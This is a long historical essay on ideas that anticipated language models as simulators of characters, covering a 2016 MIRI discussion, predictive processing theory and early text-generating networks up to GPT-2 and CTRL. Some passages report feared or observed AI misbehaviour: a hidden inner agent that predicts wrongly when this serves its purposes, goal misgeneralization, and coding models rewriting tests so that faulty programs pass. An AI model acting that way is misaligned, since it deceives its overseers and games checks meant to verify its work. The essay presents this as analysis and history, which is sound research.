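In early 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, by then called MIRI, published notes from a conversation about act-based and goal-directed systems. MIRI (2016) listed them as new on 5 March, and the comments below them probably followed soon after. According to the notes, a predictor of people would need some planning machinery inside it, and simulated planners might try to break out of the system. Building such a predictor would probably also require understanding planning.

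Dewey questioned this last point, which he had already argued about with Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. He expected people to build predictors that could handle many kinds of system without anyone understanding each kind beforehand, and asked why planners should be different. Much of the discussion appears in *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments.

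Taylor replied by paraphrasing Soares, who argued that anyone who expects a predictor to work on human planners should be able to explain how. The predictor could simulate a person physically, but that would take far too much computing power. It could instead work out what the person is trying to achieve and use its own planning ability to find what the person would do. To trust the result, people would need to understand that planning ability, including how it handles the unsolved problems of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Dewey's side might reply that people had built computer vision without fully understanding sight. Soares thought vision was easier because it doesn't require a long series of thoughts, and that planning towards the wrong goal is much more dangerous than misidentifying an object.

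Dewey thought there was a third option, in which a learned model represents a person at the level of thoughts and habits, with far less computation than a simulation of the brain. He didn't see why the model would need built-in planning to predict planners, any more than it would need built-in weather to predict the weather. "Humans use neural nets to plan, after all!" he added.

Taylor then gave her own reason for doubt. When people work on a hard problem, they keep deciding what to think about next. To predict someone's answer to a long mathematics question, a predictor might have to divide the question into parts and solve each one, and it would do badly if it chose unhelpful parts. Recognizing shallow patterns might be enough to predict a minute of thought but not two weeks. Taylor didn't think ordinary neural networks could decide what to think about, but she thought neural Turing machines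 might be able to. DeepMind had introduced these networks in 2014, giving them a separate memory that they learned to read from and write to.

She mainly feared a predictor that was good at planning but mediocre at working out what people want. It might predict human plans well during training and then, in a new situation, output a very effective plan for the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues later described a maze agent that fails in much the same way, because it learned to look for red things instead of doors.

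Dewey distinguished whether a network could learn to predict planners from whether anyone would understand how it did so. Taylor agreed that a network could probably learn to plan without anyone understanding its planning, but she thought people might still need to understand planning to train a *safe* predictor of planners. When Dewey asked whether "safe" meant anything more than "accurate", she answered that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a partly accurate one might not be. In the worst case, the network might contain an agent that predicts correctly except when a wrong prediction serves its purposes. Taylor said she wasn't completely convinced by the argument and was trying to put it as strongly as possible. By the end, Dewey thought they largely agreed.

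Christiano, who joined the discussion, mostly agreed with Soares's argument that replacing an agent with a predictor of people doesn't remove the hard part. Something inside the predictor still has to do the planning, and if a brute-force search produced it, nobody will know how it works. But he disagreed about what researchers should do. He wanted them to start with the safety problems of existing machine learning, and he thought Yudkowsky kept avoiding the most plausible scenario, in which deep learning was a central ingredient of powerful AI. Another reply called a predictor with the wrong decision theory a "really mild failure mode" compared with a malignant one.

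### How the dispute turned out

Dewey was right about what people would need to understand. OpenAI built GPT-3 without a planning component or a theory of planning, and the model could continue a business plan or a detective's reasoning because its training text contained examples of both. Taylor had already conceded that this was possible, so it counts against Soares's original claim more than against her final position.

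Taylor was right that long problems need a series of thoughts, but the solution was simpler than a separate memory. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it can read everything it has already written. If it has to multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, then that 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two to get 1,692. Each written result is available for the next step, so an ordinary network can set its next task by writing it down. The model can learn to do this from prediction because people write down their reasoning too. Christiano had expected that part of the system would need reinforcement learning, and companies later used it to make models much better at long reasoning.

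There is also evidence of planning inside these networks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a Claude model's computation as it wrote rhyming verse and found that it often chose the rhyming word before it began the line. This fits what Taylor and Christiano both expected, though the model's training had included more than prediction.

Taylor's main fear has not come true for base models in the form she described. It requires a model to be better at planning than at working out what people want, and language models were mostly worse at planning. GPT-3 could often infer from a few lines what a writer wanted, but its long plans were poor. Systems that competently pursue the wrong goal have mostly appeared after reinforcement learning, for example coding models that rewrite a test so that their faulty program passes. As base models become better planners, prediction alone could still produce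 the mismatch Taylor feared.

Theoretical disagreement has continued since. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, objected that people usually make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, without involving an agent that tries to predict well. The opposing argument is that the best-fitting model will probably be a planner anyway, because planners are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Language models are built the way the commenter described, but that doesn't refute the opposing argument, which is about what a sufficiently well-fitted model would contain.

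### One trusted person

These writings combined more of the five claims than anything before them. Christiano and Taylor both connected the first claim with the fifth. They thought a system that predicted people would have to reproduce human planning, and that one could use it to get human plans, at some risk. This earns the middle grade of anticipation. Dewey's contribution also partly met the standard for the highest grade, because he expected the kinds of model researchers were already producing to get better at predicting human decisions. That is part of the fourth claim, but he didn't forecast that such a predictor would arrive before a goal-directed superintelligence.

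The third claim, about characters with conflicting goals, is largely missing. Christiano wanted to predict one carefully chosen person in order to inherit that person's judgement. His design would have failed if it could answer as a fraudster or a fool depending on the opening words. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did imagine vast numbers of simulated people, but only as hypotheses or experimental subjects. The agents in Christiano's universal prior have every kind of goal, but they would all try to look like the same honest source until the moment came to cheat.

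Starting from one person also hid the practical importance of text. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 50 years produces about 290 million words, roughly a thousandth of the amount of text that GPT-3 trained on. Even a complete recording of a life would therefore be far too little for a network of that kind to learn both the language and the person from scratch. It would have to learn from many other people first. With the universal prior, this problem hardly comes up, because an ideal predictor needs much less data and has unlimited computing power. (In 2019, when GPT-2 had made learning from everybody's text a practical matter, people discussing it took up several of these ideas again.)

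Learning from everybody also weakens the objection that imitation can't compete. A system that copies one doctor is limited to that doctor's knowledge, but a predictor trained on the medical literature has to be able to continue papers by both cardiologists and dermatologists, and a user can draw on both specialties in the same conversation.

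## Predictive processing and the modelled self, 2004 to 2018

When Dewey remarked that humans use neural nets to plan, some neuroscientists and philosophers already had a theory, called predictive processing, that the brain works mainly by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. The idea goes back to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued around 1860 that the brain has to infer what is in the world from its effects on the senses. If the theory is right, every human is an example of what a network can become by learning to predict. The theory therefore gave people who knew it a good starting point for thinking about language models, but also reasons to expect a machine quite unlike a base model.

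### A loop of prediction and correction

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, brought a version of the idea to a wide audience in 2004. Hawkins and Blakeslee's *On Intelligence* argued that the brain remembers sequences of events and uses them to predict what comes next. Macmillan's summary of the book defines intelligence as the brain's capacity "to predict the future by analogy to the past". Hawkins thought people could build intelligent machines on this principle. But according to university course notes on the book, *Chapter 8*, he didn't expect them to act human or interact with people in human ways. In his view, fear, ambition and other human drives come largely from older parts of the brain, which a machine wouldn't need.

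Hawkins's expectation is nearly the opposite of the simulator view, in which a text predictor is best at imitating people. It was reasonable for a machine that learns from cameras and microphones, but one that learns from human writing also picks up human drives, because they help explain what people write.

The British philosopher Andy Clark gave a fuller account in a 2013 article and a book three years later. *Predictive brains* (Sotala, 2014) summarizes the article as saying that much of the brain consists of systems stacked in levels, each of which tries to predict the next output of the level below. Suppose you hear your sister coming up the stairs. A high level predicts your sister, a lower one her quick steps, and a still lower one particular sounds. As long as the sounds match, the higher levels have nothing to correct. If the steps are slow and heavy, the error travels upwards until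 some level finds a better guess, such as that your sister is carrying a suitcase.

In 2008 the philosopher Jakob Hohwy and two colleagues applied predictive processing to binocular rivalry, which occurs when one eye sees a picture of a house and the other a picture of a face. People see the house for a while, then the face, then the house again, rather than a blend of the two. They proposed that the brain has learned not to expect an object that is both a house and a face, so it settles on one. The other eye's input then remains unexplained, and the resulting error eventually makes the brain switch to the other guess.

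Some errors deserve more attention than others, because the senses are noisy. In the theory, each prediction and each signal has a precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Say you wake at night and reach for a glass that you expect to find 30 centimetres along a shelf. In the dim light it seems to be at 40. If your expectation has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, its precision is 1/4, or 0.25. If your eyesight in this light has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, its precision is 1/16, or 0.0625. The best estimate corrects the prediction by only part of the error:

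estimate = prediction + error × (precision of sight / total precision)

= 30 + 10 × (0.0625 / 0.3125) = 32

If you turn on the lamp, the standard deviation of your eyesight might drop to half a centimetre, which raises its precision to 4. The same formula then gives 39.4, so you rely mainly on your eyesight.

A network can reach the estimate without dividing, by letting the two errors pull on its guess. At 32, sight pulls the guess up with a strength of 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5 and the expectation pulls it down with a strength of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the guess stops moving. The remaining error also changes the model, though more slowly, and after a few such nights you will expect the glass further along the shelf.

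### What prediction can teach

This slower change makes the theory relevant to machine learning. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark (2016) emphasized that a system that learns by predicting doesn't need a teacher, since the world soon supplies the right answer. He called this self-supervised learning and used language as an example. Knowing grammar "and lots more too" helps in predicting the next word in a sentence, and trying to predict it is a good way to learn these things.

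Clark was writing about how brains might learn from speech, but this is also how OpenAI trained GPT-3. Alexander (2017) extended the point to ordinary facts in *Book Review*, a review of the book on his blog. For example, knowing the capital of France helps you predict the back of a geography flashcard.

Clark came about as close as Mahoney to the first of the five claims, that predicting human text well requires modelling the people and situations behind it. His "lots more" doesn't mention people, but two pages later he wrote that a good model for vision might combine representations of "interacting agents, objects, motives, and motions". Together, the two passages come close to the claim, though Clark didn't connect them.

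He also described a working neural network that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It learned to produce such images as well as sort them, with some fine-tuning afterwards. On 10,000 new images, it made fewer sorting errors than any standard network not designed specially for the task. Because it had learned how digits and their labels go together, it could also generate an image from a label. Given the label 3, it would draw a 3 in different handwriting each time.

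This network is a small simulator, and the label is its prompt. It could draw a neat 3 or a scrawled 7, and neither style was more its own than the other.

### Imagination and dreams

Clark thought that brains could generate in the same way. To turn a high-level guess that there is a cat in the room into a prediction of what the eyes will receive, the brain must be able to produce something like the sight of a cat. The same ability lets it imagine one. In his view, perceiving and imagining differ mainly in how much the senses constrain the result. Alexander's review and Clark's *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019) both describe perception as "controlled hallucination", though Clark sometimes preferred to call hallucination uncontrolled perception.

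Leila Reddy and colleagues had found evidence for this overlap in 2010. They trained a program to tell from brain scans whether a person was looking at a tool, food, a face or a building. When it used activity in areas that represent whole objects, the program also worked for people who only imagined these things, and a program trained on imagining worked for seeing. From activity in the areas that first process signals from the eyes, the researchers could identify what people saw but not what they imagined. Clark suggested that imagining usually involves only the higher levels of the model, which would explain why it tends to be less detailed.

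The glass example also applies to dreams. During sleep, the precision of sensory errors falls sharply. If it fell to zero, the formula would give 30 wherever the glass was, and the model would rely only on its own predictions. With nothing to check them against, those predictions can become very implausible. One of Clark's examples is the actress Helena Bonham Carter, who dreamed while pregnant that she gave birth to a frozen chicken.

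A language model generating text is in a similar position, because it continues its own output with no outside text to correct it. In 2017, Alexander explained lucid dreams and out-of-body experiences by saying that we have "a top-notch world-simulator" in our heads, so we shouldn't be surprised if we sometimes perceive ourselves in simulated worlds.

### The self as part of the model

The body causes much of what its brain senses, so a good model of those causes has to include the body. Clark used this to explain why people can't tickle themselves. The brain predicts the touch of their own fingers, so they feel it less. For the same reason, people who are asked to press back as hard as an experimenter pressed on their finger usually press too hard. Two children who are each trying to return an equal push can therefore end up in a fight.

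Some authors extended this idea from the body to the person. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had argued in 2003 that nobody has ever been or had a self. In his view, people have a self-model and mistake it for a self because they can't recognize it as a model. In 2017 Hohwy and John Michael described the self as the brain's inferred model of the hidden causes of its own behaviour. To predict where you will be at one o'clock, for instance, it helps to know that you get hungry around then and can't resist the bakery.

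Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, had come closer still to the simulator view in a 1992 essay on the self. He imagined a novel-writing machine whose first book begins "Call me Gilbert". The book reads like Gilbert's autobiography, but Dennett thought of the machine as having no self at all. The machine produces a character without being that character, which is part of the third claim and the same distinction between simulator and simulacrum that Janus named 30 years later. But Dennett was making a point about people, whose brains he thought tell a similar story about a self. His example doesn't require the machine to have learned by prediction or to produce characters with conflicting goals.

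Theories of the self-model describe one main self per brain. A brain receives all its input through the same body for decades, so a single modelled self explains much of that input. Training text has no such constant author. "I" may be a nurse in one document and a retired colonel in the next, and a predictor has to handle both. Going from one modelled self to many would have been a short step for someone thinking about text, but the theorists were mostly thinking about bodies.

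### A predictor that acts

So far, the theory supports the simulator view fairly well. But it also explains action, and the explanation makes the predictor an agent.

In the example of the glass, you can remove the error of 10 centimetres by changing your estimate to 40 or by pushing the glass to 30. Clark explained the difference with a comparison borrowed from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Perception works like an inventory of a shopping basket, which has to match what is already there, while action works like a shopping list, which determines what goes into the basket.

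Clark thought this was how people move. To raise your arm, your brain strongly predicts the feeling of a raised arm. Signals from your joints conflict with this prediction because the arm is still down, and reflexes remove the error by lifting it. Researchers call this active inference, because the system makes its predictions come true by acting.

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston turned the idea into a general principle about living things. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so over time it must avoid sensations that would be improbable for its kind, as being out of water is for a fish. The surprise of a sensation is the negative logarithm of its probability, the same quantity as the penalty in training a language model. A brain can't calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can minimize a related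 quantity, which Friston called free energy:

free energy = surprise + gap

The gap measures how far the brain's beliefs about the causes are from the best possible beliefs given its model, and it is never negative. Perception reduces the gap by improving the brain's beliefs, while action reduces the surprise itself by changing what the senses receive.

A well-known objection is that such a creature would look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise it. The usual answer is that evolution has given animals expectations that a dark room doesn't meet. If an animal expects to be well fed, hunger counts as an error, and it will go looking for food.

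The answer preserves the theory by having some expectations serve as goals. Clark acknowledged this, writing that rewards and costs become part of the model's expectations, and he quoted Friston's warning that the change makes the problem no easier to compute. In active inference, then, a system that minimizes prediction error does try to influence the world, whereas under the second claim a system trained only to predict does not. The two cases differ because a brain's actions change its later input, while a base model's training text is fixed.

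Clark also insisted that the predictive brain is not an "insulated inference engine" and that minds like ours depend on having a body and acting in a physical and social world. This gave his readers a reason not to expect much from a program that only reads, and anyone who applied it to AI would probably have started with a robot instead.

### Bridges to AI risk

Sotala, who also wrote about AI risk, summarized a theory of the brain in 2014. Alexander's review reached many more people interested in AI and happened to emphasize the parts of the theory closest to the simulator view. About a third of Clark's book is about movement, most of which Alexander said didn't seem that interesting to him. His review mostly describes a system that learns a model of the world by prediction and can run it forward. Alexander doesn't suggest that anyone might train a machine this way. A commenter saw a resemblance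 to generative adversarial networks, which learned to produce realistic pictures, but added that the two were clearly not the same.

The most serious attempt before GPT-3 to connect the theory with AI risk was *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit. Many proposals for making AI safe involved inferring what people want from their behaviour. Kulveit thought these proposals oversimplified people by treating each person as having one set of goals and a separate set of beliefs.

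Kulveit built his alternative in layers. He started with a set of models that only predict sensory input, then added active inference, and then some special expectations, such as not being hungry or having a certain social status. Each of these expectations works like a small agent that detects when its variable is off target and prompts action. The small agents compete and bargain, so the person's choices may not fit any utility function. Goals are also hard to separate from beliefs in this model. Someone who strongly expects to fail may act in ways that cause the failure, because this reduces prediction error. Kulveit was about 95% confident in predictive processing as an account of perception, 60% in active inference as a basic design of the mind, and 80% in the competing agents.

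Several parts of the simulator view appear in this essay and its comments. Kulveit wrote that minds probably spend much of their effort simulating other minds, including how those minds simulate still others. In a comment he placed "personality/narrative generation" in some of the higher layers. He also wrote that predictive processing in the narrow sense is "not agenty at all", because it only adjusts its models to reduce error, and that adding active inference makes it agent-like. This is very close to the second claim, and its grade of anticipation is the lowest.

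One commenter doubted that active inference added much. It had several versions, at least one of which could reproduce an expected utility maximizer exactly, so adopting it implied little about how people behave. The commenter also cited Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's comparison of two imaginary agents. One wants its predictions to be accurate, so it gathers some information and then tries to remove everything new from its surroundings. The other wants to learn and keeps exploring forever, which the commenter found much more human.

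Ring and Orseau's first agent values accuracy and can act to get it, like the oracle that turns the universe into uniform goo. Kulveit's distinction between the two kinds of predictive system would have been a good way to explain why the simulator view doesn't imply such behaviour.

Neither Alexander nor Kulveit imagined a trained predictor that produces characters. Alexander described how characters are generated but didn't attribute this to a machine. Kulveit mentioned a deep neural network trained on a large amount of human data, but its job was to predict what a person would want or approve of. He noted that it might commit mind crime, so he thought it could contain something like a person, but not one that anybody would talk to. His competing agents aren't simulacra either, because they are parts of one mind and compete to control one body. A different prompt is enough to produce a different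 simulacrum, which doesn't have to win control of the model from the others.

The ideas were still close enough to machine learning that Steven Byrnes drew on both Clark and Hawkins in 2019 when he wrote about the safety of self-supervised learning.

### Does a simulator become an agent?

Kulveit returned to the comparison in 2023, after Janus's essay and the release of ChatGPT. He found it hard to see any deep difference between a simulator and a generative model in the predictive processing sense. For a language model, the next token takes the place of sensory input. He then argued that a pure simulator is unstable and tends to turn into an active inference system.

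Kulveit reasoned that a language model does act, because people publish what it writes and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models. The loop from action to perception was still slow and mostly open in 2023, since companies trained new models only occasionally and on old data. Giving models access to the web, or updating them continuously, would tighten it. A paper he published that December, which he discussed in episode *32* of the podcast AXRP (2024), therefore called language models "atypical" active inference agents.

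One of his examples was a model that finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that this explanation accounts for 1% of the explanations of the formula in the training text, so the model gives it about 1% of the time. People like it and repost it five times as often as the others, so it accounts for 4.8% of the explanations that the model adds to the web. If half of the explanations in the next training set come from this new text, its share of that set is 2.9%. The next model will give the explanation almost three times as often, and the process can repeat.

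Kulveit stressed that none of this requires the model to want anything. He also expected a model that repeatedly encountered its own output to form a concept of itself. Later theories of AI identity have addressed this possibility.

The main objection is that training never rewards a model for having caused the text it predicts. In Kulveit's example, people select the text, and the same calculation would apply to a joke. Their selection spreads a piece of text, not a tendency to make the world easier to predict. Kulveit's loop is real and could gradually change what models write and what people believe, but active inference in brains involves acting to reduce later errors, which ordinary next-token training doesn't reward.

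A different kind of training could reward a model for making text easier to predict. Suppose a company let the model write whole conversations and scored it on how well it predicted them, including its own lines. The model could then improve its score by steering every conversation towards something predictable, such as counting to a thousand.

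## How language models before GPT-3 imitated different speakers, 2011 to 2019

When Alexander reviewed Clark's book in 2017, machine-learning researchers had been generating text for several years with networks trained only to predict. Some of these networks could write in many voices. Without reasoning about ideal predictors, people who watched them could have discovered the third claim, that a predictor run forward produces characters whose goals vary with the prompt.

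### Small cues

In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained networks to predict the next character of a text. A recurrent network reads one character at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, which is its only record of the earlier text. Each network had 4.9 million parameters (GPT-3 had about 36,000 times as many) and trained for five days on eight graphics processors. One was trained on Wikipedia, one on the New York Times and one on machine-learning papers.

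The Wikipedia network continued "The meaning of life is" with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon stopped making sense. The researchers had picked this as the most intriguing of up to ten attempts. The networks' sensitivity to small cues was more impressive. After an invented author's name, "ABC et al", the network trained on papers added a year in brackets, as in a sentence about that author's work. If an opening bracket came before the name, the network usually wrote the year without a new bracket and then closed the first one, as in a citation. It couldn't have copied these continuations, because its training papers had no author called ABC.

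Sutskever and colleagues knew Hutter's argument about compression. They wrote that associations such as "cow" with "milk" improve prediction only up to a point, after which further improvement has to come from a deeper understanding of what the text means. This is the same half of the first claim that Mahoney had stated, and it also gets the lowest grade. They also thought that with billions of connections, brute force alone might be enough to reach a higher standard of performance. That was a good guess about where progress would come from, but they didn't describe what such a network could do.

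### Choosing a writer by example

The clearest early case of a predictor that picks up on who is writing comes from handwriting. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) trained a network with about 3.7 million parameters on recordings of 221 people writing on a whiteboard that tracked the tip of the pen. The network received the words to be written and learned to predict each pen movement from the earlier ones. An average letter took more than 25 movements and a line about 700, so the network had to retain a writer's slant over hundreds of movements to predict the end of a line well.

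When Graves let the network write freely, the slant and size of its handwriting varied widely between samples but stayed much the same within each one. The predictor in the example of the unsigned letters settles on one writer in the same way.

Graves could also choose which writer the network imitated. He gave it a real line of someone's handwriting, and it continued with new words in a similar hand, without further training. This worked better for lines from the training data than for lines the network had never seen. The more he made the network favour its most probable strokes, the easier the writing was to read and the less it varied, until every sample had the same "average handwriting". Always taking the most likely continuation therefore shows fewer writers than the network can imitate.

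Graves compared generation to dreaming, because the network processes its own inventions as if they were real. But he thought it "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine with no exposure to the sensory world. His Wikipedia network, with 21.3 million parameters, produced convincing headings and links around sentences that made no sense. So Graves had the best early evidence for the third claim, but he doubted the progress that the fourth claim, about which kind of AI would come first, depends on.

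### Imitation Shakespeare

Andrej Karpathy's 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* made such networks popular. Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained one for a few hours on 4.4 megabytes of Shakespeare. It produced pages laid out like a play and generated the speakers' names as well as their lines. A clown addresses somebody as "your worship", and a lord talks about noble souls and wars. One network wrote all the parts, but few of the sentences make sense, so it is hard to tell what any of the characters want.

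A LessWrong post, *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, took the result to imply that strong AI might be near. In reply, Goldberg defended much simpler models in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*. Goodwin (2016), who later experimented with these networks, recalled being underwhelmed at first because much of Karpathy's generated text seemed little better than the output of a Markov chain. Such a chain is a table of which letter follows each short run of letters. With runs of ten letters, it too will write names in capitals followed by Shakespearean phrases, mostly by stitching together fragments of the plays. The sceptics were right that a simple model can produce a recognizable voice. The invented citations were better evidence of learning, because a table of exact matches can't produce them.

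### One network, many authors

Karpathy's method needed a separate network for each author. In *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*, Gwern tested whether one network could learn them all if every passage began with a label such as "BIBLE|" or "AUSTEN|". The first network, trained on seven authors, failed, and its "SHAKESPEARE|" passages read like a Victorian novel. Gwern then made the network larger, added more authors, and used at most a megabyte from each so that the longest works wouldn't dominate the training data.

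After a week or two of training, the final network could usually follow the labels. Gwern had it generate 13 passages, and it also generated most of their labels. Eight passages matched the style of the labelled author, four partly matched it, and one did not. That is far better than chance with 31 labels, although ten of them were useless because the downloads of those authors' works had failed.

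The labels improved prediction only slightly, which helps explain why this was difficult. A similar network without labels reached an average penalty of about 1.08 per character, and the labels lowered it to about 1.03. A network can gain nearly all the benefit of learning English without knowing who is writing, so it learns spelling and grammar first. Gwern noticed that the labels seemed to affect the style only at the very end of training. If the same holds for the people behind a text more generally, weak predictors will show little of the behavior the third claim describes, because they haven't reached the stage at which modeling the speaker improves prediction.

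### A chatbot that was both a lawyer and a doctor

Dialogue researchers also noticed the many voices, but considered them a fault. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained two chatbots at Google to predict what someone would say next. The first learned from 30 million tokens of computer helpdesk chats. Its replies included questions about the user's operating system, suggested commands and wishes for a nice night. The second learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles.

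They measured the results by perplexity, which converts the average penalty into a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 17 equally likely words. The film chatbot scored 17, compared with 28 for a model based on counting five-word sequences. The helpdesk chatbot scored 8, compared with 18 for a counting model.

The film chatbot gave its name as Julia and its date of birth as 20 July 1977. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le considered the lack of a consistent personality perhaps a more serious drawback than the short and sometimes unsatisfying answers.

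Good prediction would have reduced this failure, because a person who has just claimed to be a lawyer rarely claims to be a doctor in the next line. The film chatbot had trained on pairs of neighbouring sentences, so it had little opportunity to learn to keep a speaker's answers consistent over a whole conversation. It also built its replies from the most likely words, which tends to give the most typical answer to each wording of a question, much like Graves's average handwriting. Vinyals and Le called prediction the wrong objective because people usually talk to achieve something over a longer period, and they did not expect better prediction alone to solve the problem.

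### A vector for each speaker

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li and colleagues (2016) tried to fix the inconsistency, which they had seen in a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. They gave each speaker a vector, a list of numbers that the network receives each time it generates a word.

The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives the example of a user called Rob who lives in England. Rob's vector starts as arbitrary numbers. Whenever the network predicts something Rob said, training adjusts both the network and his vector to make his actual words more likely. Eventually the vector contains whatever helps to predict Rob, such as his country and his way of talking. All speakers share the rest of the network, so what it learns about English from one speaker helps it predict the others. Supplying a different speaker's vector makes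 the network reply as that speaker. A second version of the model also had a vector for the person being addressed, because people talk differently to a friend than to their boss.

The researchers tested the vectors on Twitter conversations and television scripts. According to *Hi Sheldon! Creating Deep Personalized Characters from TV Shows* (2023), the scripts covered 13 characters from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The vectors lowered perplexity by up to 12% and increased the overlap between generated and real replies by up to 20%. Human judges also found the answers more consistent.

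Jiwei Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), defines a persona as the character that an artificial agent, "as actor, plays or performs" in conversation. This definition is very close to the distinction between a simulator and its simulacra. Combined with a network that can play any of its speakers, it makes up half of the third claim and deserves the lowest grade of anticipation. The definition covers a character's background, language and style of interaction, but not goals.

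PersonaChat, a dataset that Saizheng Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, replaced the vectors with plain text. Paid workers wrote 1,155 short character descriptions of about five sentences each. One character, for example, likes to ski and hates Mexican food. Other workers chatted in pairs, each playing one of these characters and getting to know the other, which produced nearly 11,000 conversations. A network trained on this data predicts the next line from the description and the conversation so far. A few written sentences were therefore enough to set up a character, as in a prompt for GPT-3. But the researchers had to collect special data to get this behaviour, while GPT-3 learned it from ordinary text.

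### A defect or a setting

These researchers saw many voices as a problem mainly because they were building systems for people to talk to. Someone chatting with an assistant expects it to be the same person throughout. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) called a consistent personality vital for people to trust such systems. Passing Turing's test also requires consistency, since a judge who hears about two different careers within minutes will suspect a machine. *Assigning personality/identity to a chatting machine for coherent conversation generation* (2017) cited this problem and aimed to give a chatbot one fixed identity that its developers specified in advance.

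The way researchers measured success had a similar effect, because they compared a generated reply with what one real person had said at that point. By this standard, a good reply in another person's voice counts as an error, and information about the speaker is valuable because it removes uncertainty. Li and colleagues listed game characters among the possible uses, so they saw an advantage in having many voices. But they wanted the developer to select the voice, and had no particular reason to study what the network would do if nobody selected one.

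### What better prediction was for

Other researchers wanted better language models mainly as components of other systems. In February 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz, Vinyals and three colleagues at Google published *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, which cut the best perplexity on a standard test from 51.3 to 30.0. They wrote that better language models are valuable because they often reduce errors in speech recognition or improve translations. For example, a speech recognition program may be unable to tell by sound whether someone said "recognize speech" or "wreck a nice beach", so it uses the language model to estimate which is more probable. A model in this role only scores sentences that another program proposes, so it never generates text in which characters could appear.

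The test also hid them. It consisted of about a billion words of news with the sentences in random order, which, as the GPT-2 paper later pointed out, removes all long-range structure. A model can't learn to keep track of a speaker if the next sentence is almost always by somebody else. The limits in the title were limits on perplexity, and the paper doesn't discuss what a model could write if it kept improving.

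By 2017 Jozefowicz had moved to OpenAI, where he, Alec Radford and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although nobody had labelled the reviews for this. Using that unit alone, they could sort film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

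This "sentiment neuron" is good evidence for the first claim, that predicting human text well requires modelling the people who wrote it. The network also imitated more than style, since it could write as either a delighted customer or an angry one, and the two want different things from their readers.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could take in 1,024 tokens at a time. They trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links that had received at least three points from other users. This gave about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, from far more kinds of writer than earlier models had usually learned from.

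The paper's central idea was that ordinary text contains demonstrations of tasks. People quote a French phrase and then translate it, for instance, so a model that predicts such passages well must learn to translate. A prompt could then select the task:

- After a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:", which people online put before a summary. The model's next sentences served as the summary. They scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with a human summary, compared with 15.0 without the added letters.
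- For translation, they supplied pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, then a new sentence and another equals sign.
- For factual questions, they put several questions and answers first.

The results were mostly weak. GPT-2's summary scored only slightly higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, which scored 21.0. The model answered 4.1% of the factual questions correctly. It scored 11.5 on translation from French to English, while the best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. The translation score was still surprising, since the researchers had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French were left.

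The paper discusses the prompt as a way to select a task, but the samples show that it also selected a speaker. In one sample, which the researchers did not handpick, GPT-2 was given a blog post about what to wear with a pair of trainers. It continued in the first person as a blogger who regretted changing shoes because the new ones made their feet look bigger. The blogger had recognizable preferences but didn't keep to them, and ended by recommending the shoes with a suit. The same model also continued an encyclopedia article on Muslim Spain and a guide to the ghosts in Pac-Man.

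OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) came closer to describing this. It called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the prompt, and listed impersonating people online as a possible misuse. This description gets the lowest grade for part of the third claim and for the dangerous side of the fifth, which is that people would get useful or dangerous work from the system through its characters. OpenAI also reported that only about half of the samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

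Keeping up a voice was particularly hard. Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019) reported that when Gwern gave GPT-2 several poems by Alexander Pope, the model matched Pope's style for one couplet and then drifted into gibberish. Gwern also returned to labels that year. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* describes how he retrained a small version of GPT-2 on 117 megabytes of verse, with a label at the start of every line to identify its source.

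### Control codes and a game

In September 2019 Nitish Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that used the same idea on a much larger scale. During training, each text began with a control code for its source or type, such as "Reviews", "Horror" or "Legal". A user could put a code before the prompt to choose what kind of text would follow, and could specify how many stars a review should give.

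The researchers also used the codes in reverse, to estimate where a given text might have come from. This is the same calculation as in the example of the unsigned letters, but with probabilities from a real network. Keskar and colleagues treated the variety as something to control, and their paper's full title describes CTRL as a model for "controllable generation".

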